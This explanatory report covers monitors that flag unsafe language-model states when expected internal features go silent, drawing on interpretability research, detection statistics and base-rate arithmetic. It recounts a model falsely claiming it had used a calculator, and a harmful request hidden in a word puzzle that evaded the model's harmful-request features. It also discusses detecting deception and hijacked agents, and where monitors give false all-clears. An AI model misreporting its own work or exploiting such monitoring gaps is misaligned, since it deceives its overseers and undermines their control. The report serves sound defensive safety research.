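# Detecting unsafe model states from missing activity

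## What it means to look for missing activity

Monitors that read a neural network's internal activity usually look for a warning sign, such as a pattern that accompanies lying. A less common kind raises an alarm when activity that normally accompanies sound processing is missing. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, once wrote that it had used a calculator to work out the cosine of 23423, but it had no access to one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the model's internal steps and found no sign of a real calculation, though their method shows only part of what a model computes.

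Developers could also read what a model writes, including the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that models now do more of their work internally, without writing it down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This has led to interest in monitors that read the internal activity directly.

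### Activations, features and circuits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers. An activation is one such number, the value that a unit, or a direction (a fixed weighted mix of units), takes on a given input. The lists carry the model's working state, but people can't understand it by looking at the numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by translating the numbers into sentences.

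A single unit in a model often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units. Examining units one at a time therefore doesn't help much. Researchers instead look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as "this is a request for instructions".

The older tool for this is the probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To train one, researchers record the model's activations on inputs with and without the property, then train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place the peak of this work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used probes to test whether a layer encoded facts such as a sentence's length or grammar.

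With a probe, a person picks the property in advance. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a family of methods that drops this requirement, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is its best-known member. An SAE rewrites a model's activations as a short list of active features from a large dictionary, each entry of which is called a latent. In the usual design, the SAE computes the value of each latent from the list of activations *h* as

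latent = max(0, *w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *w* is a list of weights and *b* a constant, both learned in training. To compute a latent's value, the SAE multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and *b*, and replaces any negative total with zero. It then approximates the original activations using the few latents above zero. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding the activations accurately and for using few latents. People name the latents afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them.

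Almost every latent in the dictionary is zero on any given input, so a zero reading is ordinary. It matters only if the latent belongs to an expected feature, meaning one that is normally active when the model processes that kind of input properly. An expected feature is silent when its reading is at or near zero, or below its normal range.

Features also act on one another. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, its features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues drew this chain as an attribution graph, a partial map of which active features led to a particular output.

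The graph shows only part of the model's computation. To make it, researchers first build a replacement model, which imitates the original with parts that are easier to interpret. Where the imitation is inaccurate, they insert an error node, a placeholder for computation that nobody can interpret. Then they prune the features that contributed little. A step can therefore be missing from the graph because the model never took it, because it is hidden in an error node, or because the researchers pruned it.

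### From a reading to an alarm

To call a reading low, a monitor needs a baseline, which is a set of trusted inputs from which it learns what normal activity looks like. It also needs a rule that turns readings into a decision. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies one of the simplest possible rules. Each step of a model's output gets a score *s*, where higher means safer, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first step where *s* falls below a threshold λ. The scores in the paper come mostly from a second model that checks the text, but the rule would work just as well on the reading of an expected feature. For a feature linked to danger, the monitor would instead raise an alarm when the reading rises above the threshold.

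Two numbers measure how well such a monitor works, and we can compute both from a toy example. Suppose a monitor watches one expected feature and treats low readings as suspicious. The feature reads 9, 8, 6 and 3 on four normal cases, and 5 and 1 on two problem cases.

Pairing each problem case with each normal case gives eight pairs. The problem case at 1 is lower than all four normal cases, and the problem case at 5 is lower than three of them, so the monitor ranks seven of the eight pairs correctly. That fraction, 7/8 or 0.875, is the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random problem case above a random normal case, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. An analyst who assumed that *high* readings indicate a problem would get 1/8, or 0.125, from the same six numbers. An absence signal that nobody was looking for can therefore appear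 in a table of results as a score far below 0.5.

The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that set off the alarm, and it depends on the threshold the operator chooses. If the toy monitor's alarm goes off below 2, it catches one of the two problem cases and has a false positive rate of zero. If the alarm goes off below 5.5, it catches both, but the normal case at 3 also sets off the alarm, so the false positive rate rises to 25%. The AUROC is 0.875 at both thresholds.

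An operator also has to decide how to combine many readings from the same task, as Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. If a monitor takes ten independent readings during a harmless task, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and any one of them can trigger the alarm, the chance of a false alarm on that task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Absence signals seem especially prone to this problem, because a feature that normally responds to a request need not be active at every word of it. A monitor that reacts to any single dip would go off constantly. It probably makes more sense to raise the alarm only if the feature's highest reading over the whole passage is low.

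### Silent features, encoded absences and false all-clears

It is easy to confuse three arrangements that all involve something missing, and they support very different conclusions.

An absence signal is a warning triggered when an expected feature is inactive. The calculator case would fit if a question called for arithmetic and the model answered with a number, but no arithmetic features were active in between. The monitor has to establish both that the input is of a kind that normally activates the feature and that the feature's activation is low. If it checked only for low activation, a monitor for missing arithmetic would also flag poems and recipes.

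An encoded absence is a different matter. Here a neuron becomes *more* active because a concept is missing from the input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define it by a comparison. Take an input *x* and let *C* be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. The neuron encodes the concept's absence if adding the concept lowers its activation:

activation(*x*, *C* = 1) < activation(*x*, *C* = 0)

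A neuron that responds to the absence of a concept is easy to build. It needs a negative connection from whatever detects the concept, plus another input that keeps it active the rest of the time. An image classifier can use one to recognise an Irish setter partly by the lack of another breed's snout. Fruit flies have similar cells that respond to rightward motion when there is no leftward motion, which helps them tell ordinary movement from a looming predator.

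Lindsey and colleagues describe "unknown name" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that any name seems to switch on by default. Features for familiar people then suppress them, but an obscure name leaves them active. A monitor that raised an alarm when the "unknown name" features were highly active would use a presence signal, because it would respond to the appearance of activity linked to a problem, even though that activity means that something is missing. A monitor could detect the same event one step earlier in the circuit, where the features for familiar people are silent, and it would then use an absence signal. Whether a study measured absence therefore depends on which feature it read, and can't be determined from a description of the event alone.

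Hesse and colleagues also raise a complication with silent features generally. Many networks set every negative value to zero before passing it on, so a unit that was actively suppressed gives the same reading as one that nothing triggered.

The remaining case is a false all-clear, in which a feature linked to danger is inactive and someone wrongly concludes that there is no danger. Lindsey and colleagues studied a harmful request that hid its subject in a simple word puzzle. The model's features for harmful requests did not activate at first, because the model spelled out the answer letter by letter without combining the letters into the concept. An operator who relied on those features would have allowed the request. Schirmer and colleagues warn that missed detections like this create a false sense of security.

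An absence signal is useful when it's easy to tell what kind of input has arrived but hard to tell whether the model is handling it properly. Harmful-request features don't fit this description. A harmful request should activate them, so their inactivity could be a warning sign, but only if the monitor has some other way to identify the request as harmful. In that case, it would hardly need the features.

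The rest of this report is mainly about treating the silence of an expected feature as an alarm. It also covers encoded absences and silent danger features, mostly because studies of them are easy to mistake for evidence about this kind of alarm.

### The case for learning only from normal behaviour

A presence signal has to be built from examples of the problem. *GAVEL* (2026), a paper on rule-based monitoring of activations, describes the standard method, which is to collect a dataset that represents a behaviour such as lying and derive from it a measure of how strongly the concept is present. For some dangers, that dataset is hard to get. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has suitable examples of strategic deception, which they define as a system's systematic attempt to create a false belief to get some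 outcome.

Examples of deception are hard to label. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may only be carrying out a reflex. A model that lies when told to play a liar may just be following instructions. A prompt meant to induce a lie sometimes seems to change what the model treats as true, which arguably makes its statement honest. Other concepts also lack clear positive and negative examples, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists how to probe for them as an unsolved question.

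An absence signal can be built without examples of misbehaviour. The builder records the expected feature on trusted inputs and sets the alarm threshold at the bottom of its normal range. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent normal cases to be 95% confident that at most 5% of future normal cases will trigger the alarm, provided the future cases resemble the old ones.

The idea of judging a model against its own normal workings goes back to *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of learning what a model has worked out but does not report. The post's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. In the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. A thief could swap it for a fake and leave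 the picture unchanged, but the normal explanation for the picture would no longer hold. ARC proposes finding that explanation inside the model and checking whether it still applies to each new prediction. This differs from detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the model's training data or the monitor's baseline. A model may process an OOD input normally, and it may process a familiar-looking input abnormally.

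ARC's proposal covers more than missing activity, since a new mechanism counts as a departure from the normal explanation just as much as an inactive one does. Scoring methods used in practice mix the two. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests several, including the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of activations lies from the average on trusted inputs, allowing for how much the trusted activations vary. If a single feature averages 7 on trusted inputs with a standard deviation of 1, readings of 4 and 10 both get a distance of 3, so the score doesn't distinguish low activity from high. Another method counts the SAE latents that are active on a new input but never were on the trusted ones, so it responds only to additions. A detector of either sort may work well, but that is evidence about missing activity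 only if someone checks that low readings caused the detections.

When a monitor learns only from normal behaviour, someone has to check that the baseline contains no misbehaviour, because the monitor would learn it as normal. The 59 cases put a limit on false alarms but don't measure how many real problems the alarm would catch. To measure that, a researcher needs examples of the problem, which brings back the difficulty that Smith and colleagues describe.

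Some of the evidence on absence signals comes from researchers who switch off parts of circuits to see what depends on them. Others run controlled tests on image classifiers and language models, and a few have built monitors that act on low readings. Other evidence comes from case reports about single models and from studies that check the measuring tools.

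## How much a silent feature can prove

An operator who sees that an expected feature has gone silent wants to know how likely it is that something is wrong. Part of the answer is the likelihood ratio of silence:

ratio = P(silent | unsafe) / P(silent | normal)

An unsafe input here is one on which the model goes wrong in the way the operator cares about. The numerator is the probability that the feature is silent on an unsafe input, which is also the share of problems the alarm would catch. The denominator is the probability that it is silent on a normal input, which is the false positive rate. A ratio of 1 means that silence is equally common on unsafe and normal inputs, so it gives no evidence about which kind an input is. A ratio of 16 means that silence is sixteen times as common on unsafe inputs as on normal ones.

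### Absence as evidence

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually false. If it were literally true, absence signals could never work. Tracks in the snow around a cabin are more likely if a bear has visited than if none has, so finding no tracks should make a visit seem less probable. Similarly, a feature that is active more often on normal inputs than on unsafe ones is silent more often on unsafe ones, so the likelihood ratio of silence (unsafe to normal) is above 1.

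Missing bear tracks are evidence that there is no bear only if someone looked for tracks, and a silent feature is evidence only if the monitor reads the right layer and the right word. Stephens also imagines a friend at the cabin who always covers up bear tracks. Clean snow is then equally likely with or without a bear, so it isn't evidence either way. A silent feature is just as uninformative if a recording fault sets every reading to zero.

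Stephens concedes that this reasoning shows which way the evidence points but not how strong it is. The philosopher Elliott Sober holds that absence is typically very weak evidence, and Strevens (2008) examines this view in *Objective Evidence and Absence* using the search for fossils. If an expedition finds no fossil of an intermediate species, that counts a little against the species' existence. But nobody knows how likely the expedition was to find a fossil if the species did exist, since that depends on where the animals lived, how they died and where the team dug. Strevens argues that without this probability, scientists can't tell whether the species never existed or they haven't looked hard enough.

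Many features would be weak evidence of an unsafe state when silent, because they are silent on most normal inputs too. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of normal inputs and 0.1% of unsafe ones. Its activity is a hundred times as common on normal inputs, so it is good evidence that an input is safe. But its silence is only 1.11 times as common on unsafe inputs as on normal ones (0.999/0.90).

A feature's silence is strong evidence of an unsafe state only if the feature is active on nearly every normal input and on few unsafe ones. A hypothetical feature that is active on 95% of normal inputs and 20% of unsafe ones is silent on 5% of normal inputs and 80% of unsafe ones, so silence is 16 times as likely on an unsafe input. Making the feature more reliable on normal inputs can increase this ratio more than making it silent on more unsafe ones. Silence on every unsafe input would alone raise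 the ratio only to 20, whereas activity on 99% of normal inputs would instead raise it to 80.

A developer who has no examples of unsafe inputs can measure only the denominator of the ratio, which is how often the feature is silent on normal inputs. The numerator, how often it is silent on unsafe inputs, can't exceed 1, so the denominator still sets a ceiling on the ratio. If a feature is silent on 5% of normal inputs, its ratio can't be above 20.

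The ratio also depends on what counts as silent. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, a guide to medical tests, distinguishes the ratio for an exact test value from the ratio for a range of values. Suppose "silent" means a reading below 2, and 60% of unsafe inputs but only 1% of normal ones read exactly zero. A reading of zero then has a ratio of 60. Another 20% of unsafe inputs and 4% of normal ones read between zero and 2, where the ratio is 5. An alarm that merges the two groups gives both a ratio of 16, so an operator should keep the reading as well as the alarm.

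### When problems are rare

To get from the ratio to the chance that an alarm is true, we need the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are unsafe. The rule uses odds, meaning the number of unsafe inputs for each normal one:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × ratio

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unsafe, or 100 out of 100,000. The feature with a ratio of 16 is silent on 80 of these and on 4,995 (5%) of the 99,900 normal inputs. If each silence triggers an alarm, only 80 of the 5,075 alarms are true, or about 1.6%. If the feature were active on just 80% of normal inputs, the ratio would fall to 4 and about 0.4% of alarms would be true.

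The monitor is still somewhat useful at 1.6%. Someone who checked every alarm would find 80 of the 100 problems by looking at about 5% of the inputs. That may be fine if each alarm triggers a low-compute check by another model, but it would be intolerable if each alarm blocked a user's request.

These numbers are close to those of real detectors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors of AI agents that have started to serve an attacker. Most of these detectors use the record of the agent's calls to tools, such as email and payment services, rather than the model's activations, but the arithmetic is the same. One simple classifier has an AUROC of 0.879. At its chosen threshold, it flags 77.1% of hijacked sessions and 19.2% of harmless ones, a ratio of about 4. If 2% of sessions are attacks, it raises about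 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% are attacks, 0.4% of its alerts are true, the same share as for the weaker invented feature.

A better detector in the same study has a ratio of about 15, and 24% of its alarms are true when 2% of sessions are attacks. That percentage depends heavily on the base rate, which is hard to see in ordinary tests because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. If half of a test set were unsafe, 94% of the alarms from a feature with a ratio of 16 would be true. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which tests detectors of hidden intentions in language models, reports that the share of true alarms collapses once such intentions make up only 5% of cases.

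Intrusion detection in computer security has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which belong to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. If it caught only 70% of them, the share of true alarms would fall from 66% to 58%, so this share depends far more on the false alarm rate than on how many intrusion records the detector misses. Axelsson expected security officers to start ignoring a system whose alarms were usually false.

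The same calculation can be reversed to find the likelihood ratio a monitor needs. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by a model, assumes a base rate of 8%. Its target is for a monitor to miss at most 25% of cases and for at least 70% of its alarms to be correct, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 27. None of the models tested balanced the two requirements well enough for reliable use.

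If 1 input in 1,000 is unsafe, the feature's rate of silence on unsafe inputs must be at least 999 times its rate on normal ones for half the alarms to be true. A feature that is silent on 80% of unsafe inputs could therefore be silent on at most 0.08% of normal ones. To be 95% confident that it meets this limit, a developer would need about 3,700 independent normal cases without a single silence, using the same method that gave Gao 59 normal cases for a 5% limit.

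The medical paper *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* points out that a likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how common the disease is. That makes it convenient to reuse in other settings, but it still depends on which healthy people took the test. For example, Abbasi and colleagues' simple classifier flags 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. The classifier's likelihood ratio is about 6.5 against the ordinary sessions and 2 against the hard ones. Similarly, a developer who measures an expected feature only on plain, typical requests will probably overestimate how strongly its silence indicates an unsafe state.

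### Combining several features

Requiring silence from several features at once can raise the ratio. If two features each have a ratio of 16 and are independent, the ratios multiply to give 256. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 20% of alarms would then be true. However, the alarm would catch only 64% of unsafe inputs (0.8 × 0.8), down from 80% with one feature. Sounding the alarm when *either* feature is silent would catch 96% of unsafe inputs, but it would also flag 9.75% of normal inputs, so the ratio would drop to about 10.

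The multiplication is valid only if the two features fall silent independently of each other, both among normal inputs and among unsafe inputs. If they always fall silent together, the second adds no evidence and the ratio stays at 16. This seems a serious risk for features from the same circuit, where one may activate the other.

Partial overlap also weakens the evidence. Suppose the second feature is silent on half of the normal inputs that silence the first, while the two remain independent on unsafe inputs. Both are then silent on 2.5% of normal inputs instead of 0.25%. The ratio is 25.6, and only about 2.5% of alarms are true.

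A developer can check for overlap on trusted inputs by counting how often both features are silent. If each feature is silent on 50 of 1,000 trusted inputs, two independent features would both be silent on two or three of them, while two that always fall silent together would both be silent on all 50. Checking for overlap on unsafe inputs requires examples of the problem.

### The value of an all-clear

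By the same arithmetic, a danger detector's silence can offer little reassurance. Suppose a detector catches 70% of dangerous cases and has a false positive rate of 1%. It is silent on 30% of dangerous cases and 99% of safe ones, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.99, or about 0.3. If 1% of cases are dangerous, silence lowers the risk only to about 0.3%. Out of 100,000 cases, the detector would be silent on 98,310, including 300 dangerous ones.

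An alarm from this detector is much stronger evidence than silence. Its likelihood ratio is 70, which raises the risk from 1% to about 41%. The difference arises because the detector rarely raises an alarm on safe cases but fairly often stays silent on dangerous ones. Eliminating false alarms would hardly make silence more reassuring. For silence to cut the risk to a tenth of its starting value, the detector would have to catch about 90% of dangerous cases.

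Of the cases the detector passes, 99.7% are safe. That figure can easily mislead, because 99% of all cases were safe to begin with. Axelsson notes that when intrusions are rare, almost every case without an alarm is harmless, however poor the detector is.

### When absence differs from presence

The likelihood ratio can be computed for a present signal as well as a missing one. For some instruments, the two differ only in name. A linear probe, for example, computes a score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b* from a list of activations *h*, and an alarm might go off when *s* falls below a threshold *t*. If we reverse the sign of every weight in *w* and of the constant *b*, the new score is −*s*, which rises above −*t* on exactly the same inputs.

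A probe that separates true statements from false ones can be described as a truth probe that gives low scores to lies or as a lie probe that gives them high scores, and it makes the same errors either way. A low score on a linear probe may be a useful signal, but it doesn't alone show that anything is missing inside the model.

Both ends of a direction can represent a concept. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a gender direction, where a positive value might favour "king" and a negative one "queen". A strongly negative reading on that direction would indicate the opposite concept. A reading near zero would be better evidence that neither concept is present.

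Ordinary SAE latents can't go below zero, so for them the difference between active and silent is real. Before the SAE replaces negative totals with zero, each latent is a linear score, called the pre-activation, and the sign argument applies to it. Afterwards, an active latent can still take a range of values, but a silent one is always zero. Reversing the weights then gives a different latent, which is zero wherever the original was active, rather than the original with its sign changed.

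Setting negative pre-activations to zero loses information that an absence signal could use. Suppose a latent's pre-activations are 4, 2 and −0.2 on three normal inputs and −0.3 and −5 on two problem inputs. Both problem values are lower than every normal value, so the AUROC is 1.0. After the cut at zero, the activations are 4, 2 and 0 on the normal inputs and 0 on both problem inputs. Two of the six normal-problem pairs are now ties, and the AUROC falls to 0.83. No threshold on the activations can flag the problem inputs without also flagging the third normal input.

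Other SAE designs produce zeros differently. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that each latent in a JumpReLU SAE has its own learned threshold, and any pre-activation below it becomes zero. A latent with a threshold of 3 would turn a pre-activation of 2.9 into zero, even though the input nearly activated it. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the highest latents on each input, so a latent can become zero because others increased.

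In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) gave Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google, pairs of sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", and collected the latents that the adjective had switched off at the noun. The activations of these latents were all zero, but their pre-activations could be either near zero or strongly negative. They interpret strongly negative values as suppression. Among lost latents that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% had pre-activations near zero at the noun, and few had strongly negative ones. Hesse and colleagues similarly read neurons before the activation function when they search for images that suppress them.

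Zhu and colleagues propose an SAE that keeps the readings furthest from zero, positive or negative, so that one latent can represent both "man" and "woman". They report that it reconstructs a model's activations more accurately than standard designs, though *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found it less accurate than TopK on both the language model and the vision model it tested. A monitor using such an SAE would need to distinguish zero from a large negative reading, which a simple "alarm when low" rule would not do.

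### One-sided and two-sided scores

A monitor can test whether its readings are too low or whether they are unusual in any direction. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) discusses a score of each kind for image classifiers. The one-sided score is the maximum logit. A logit is the classifier's raw score for one class of object, computed as a weighted sum of activations. An unfamiliar object tends to activate fewer of the features that count in favour of any class, so even the highest logit is low.

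The two-sided score is the Mahalanobis distance, which Johnston and colleagues also tested. If *z* is the list of readings on a new input and *μ* the list of averages on trusted inputs, the squared distance is

*D*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies on trusted inputs and how strongly each pair varies together. Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication produces a single number. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula is equivalent to dividing each feature's deviation from its average by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. Because the deviations are squared, a reading below the average counts as much as one equally far above it.

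In this example, two features, A and B, both average 7 on trusted inputs with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the distance *D* for four inputs, first with uncorrelated features and then with a correlation of 0.8. The last column is a one-sided score that adds up how far each feature falls below 7. Values above 7 add nothing to it.

| A | B | Distance, uncorrelated | Distance, correlation 0.8 | Total shortfall |
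|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 2 |

The input on which both features are low has the largest shortfall. When the features are correlated, it also has the smallest distance, tied with the input on which both are high. A and B usually move together, so the distance barely counts the second low feature as further evidence. This sensibly avoids double counting, but if a whole group of related features has shut down, a monitor based on this distance may rate the shutdown as less suspicious than a drop in a single feature.

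The distance also becomes less sensitive to any one feature as the number of features grows. With 100 independent, normally distributed features, *D*² averages 100 on normal inputs and has a standard deviation of about 14. If one feature falls three standard deviations below its average, it adds about 8 to the expected total, which ordinary variation can easily hide. Dietterich and Guyer similarly criticize the distance for weighting features by how they vary across the training data, regardless of whether they matter for the class in question. They predicted that the maximum logit would therefore be better at detecting new kinds of object, and their experiments supported this prediction.

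Testing in both directions produces more false alarms, even for a single feature. If the feature's readings on normal inputs follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of them lie more than two standard deviations below the average, and another 2.3% lie as far above it. Suppose 80% of unsafe inputs fall in the low range and none in the high range. An alarm that checks only the low range is about 35 times as likely to go off on an unsafe input as on a normal one. For a two-sided alarm, that ratio is half as large, because it has twice as many false alarms and catches no more problems. But the one-sided alarm would miss a problem that made the feature unusually active, so it makes sense only when the developer has good reason to expect silence.

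## How neural networks respond to something that is missing

A known mechanism would be the best reason to expect a feature to stop activating when something goes wrong. Researchers look for mechanisms by changing one part of a network, or of its input, and measuring the effects elsewhere. Some of these experiments have found units that become active because something else is missing, mostly dog snouts, facts about athletes or a model's usual tendency to answer "no". A monitor could therefore detect an absence by measuring the activity of such units, but none of these experiments tested whether such a monitor catches unsafe behaviour.

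### Neurons that respond to a missing concept

Hesse and colleagues built a small network by hand that copies the motion detector in a fruit fly's visual system. It takes in two consecutive video frames. The first layer measures motion to the right, *R*, and motion to the left, *L*, and the second layer combines them into two outputs:

first output = *R* − *L*

second output = 0.5*R* + 0.5*L*

If *R* is 1 and *L* is 0, the outputs are 1 and 0.5. If both are 1, the outputs are 0 and 1. Adding leftward motion lowers the first output from 1 to 0, so this output encodes the absence of leftward motion.

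The first output also needs rightward motion to be active. It is 0 when nothing moves, just as it is when the two motions cancel out. A monitor could therefore use it to detect missing leftward motion only in scenes where something moves to the right. The positive input could instead come from another source, such as an average over the previous layer or a constant. With a constant, the neuron would be active whenever the concept was missing.

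Networks can learn this arrangement by themselves. Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network on 20,000 images of scattered red and blue pixels, half of which also contained one green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" acquired a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight from a channel that responds to green. Training didn't always succeed, and the researchers report the best of five runs.

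They then tested three standard image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each unit in a network's last main layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. Some patches were random, and others came from the image regions that had activated the unit most or least. The table gives the average activation afterwards. The scales differ between networks, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

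| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Pasting in random patches lowered the activations slightly, which shows how much the pasting itself disturbs the network. The least activating patches lowered them much more in VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and a little more in ViT-B/16. The difference from random patches was statistically significant for all 512 units in VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16.

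These high counts are unsurprising. A unit encodes an absence, by definition, if any concept lowers its activation, and most units in a large network probably have such a concept. The counts show that suppression is common, but not that a typical unit would be a good detector of any particular missing thing.

The suppression seems to help the network tell similar classes apart. Units that matter for recognising one class often respond to features of that class and are suppressed by features of a similar one. One unit in ResNet-50 responds to Border Collies and is suppressed by Leonbergers, another dog breed. If a Border Collie's snout is partly hidden, the lack of Leonberger features still helps the network identify it. The researchers picked their examples by hand, but they saw the same pattern in many units.

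### Why standard explanations miss these neurons

People often explain a network's answer using attribution, which assigns each part of the input a share of the responsibility for the output. They usually compute it for the class the network predicted, on the image it was given. If the network answers "Irish setter" partly because the image contains no spaniel's snout, attribution computed this way can't assign any responsibility to the missing snout.

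Another common tool, feature visualisation, searches for the inputs that activate a unit most. These inputs leave out whatever suppresses the unit. When Hesse and colleagues applied both tools to the first output of their motion detector, the tools highlighted only the rightward motion, so anyone relying on them would have mistaken that output for a plain detector of rightward motion.

Hesse and colleagues propose a small change to each tool. Non-target attribution computes the responsibility for one class on images of *other* classes. For example, an analyst could take a picture of a spaniel and ask how much each part of it contributed to the score for "Irish setter". If the network relies on the absence of spaniel snouts, the snout will get a negative share. The second remedy is to search for the input that minimises a unit's activation:

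*x̂* = argmin *z*(*x*)

Here *z*(*x*) is the unit's value on input *x* before the activation function, and argmin gives the input where that value is lowest. Both remedies revealed the role of leftward motion in the motion detector.

Attribution is noisy, so a negative share doesn't prove that the network encodes an absence. Non-target attribution also takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. To reduce this on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues first found the patches that activated each unit least and then computed attributions only on the images that contained them. The negative attributions on those images were about 60% larger than on random images.

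An older method looks for units whose activity fits a logical rule such as "dog and NOT grass". It checks only whether the unit's active regions overlap with the concept in a set of images. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of concepts that such rules excluded, activations fell no further than with random patches. A unit can be inactive wherever there is grass without grass affecting it, so a monitor's builder would need to test changes to the input rather than just look for correlations.

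### Decisions that depend on an absence

Suppressing a unit can change a network's prediction. Hesse and colleagues took images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, found the most important unit for each, and pasted the patches that suppressed it around the border. The prediction changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches.

Suppression probably caused less than half of that effect. A patch showing a Leonberger's face suppresses the Border Collie unit, but it also adds positive evidence of a Leonberger. In a stricter version of the test, no unit's activation could rise above its original value. The prediction then changed for 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches. This is a fairer estimate of the effect of suppression alone, though it may be too low because the patches targeted only one unit per image.

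The researchers also studied a case in which depending on an absence is harmful. They trained a network to tell benign skin lesions from malignant ones, using pictures in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. The network learned to rely on whether the patch was present. It was 99% accurate on new pictures with the same pattern and 2% accurate when the pattern was reversed.

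A standard correction penalises the network during training if the patch contributes to the score for "benign". This raised accuracy on the reversed pictures to 41%, but the network still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch beside them. It no longer treated the patch as a sign of a benign lesion, but still treated the *lack* of a patch as a sign of a malignant one. Penalising the patch's effect on the scores for both "benign" and "malignant" raised accuracy on the reversed pictures to 59%, and the network recognised 43% of the malignant lesions with a patch. On pictures without any patches, accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data.

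A monitor that checked only which visible features supported the diagnosis would have missed the second half of this shortcut. Reading the suppressed unit might have revealed it, but someone would have needed to know which unit to read. These experiments cover only image classifiers. Evidence that language models respond to absences comes from other work.

### A refusal that is on by default

When Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and wrote that it could find no record of such a person. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features.

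The "can't answer" features seem to be on by default. They are activated by features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, and the "unknown name" features add to their activity. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

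Like the motion detector, the circuit has a positive input and a negative one. The conversation format activates the "can't answer" features and the known-entity features suppress them, so the "can't answer" features are most active when the known-entity features are inactive.

Lindsey and colleagues checked the circuit by changing the features directly. When they increased the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

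Increasing the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The changes that did work had to be quite large compared with the features' natural activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

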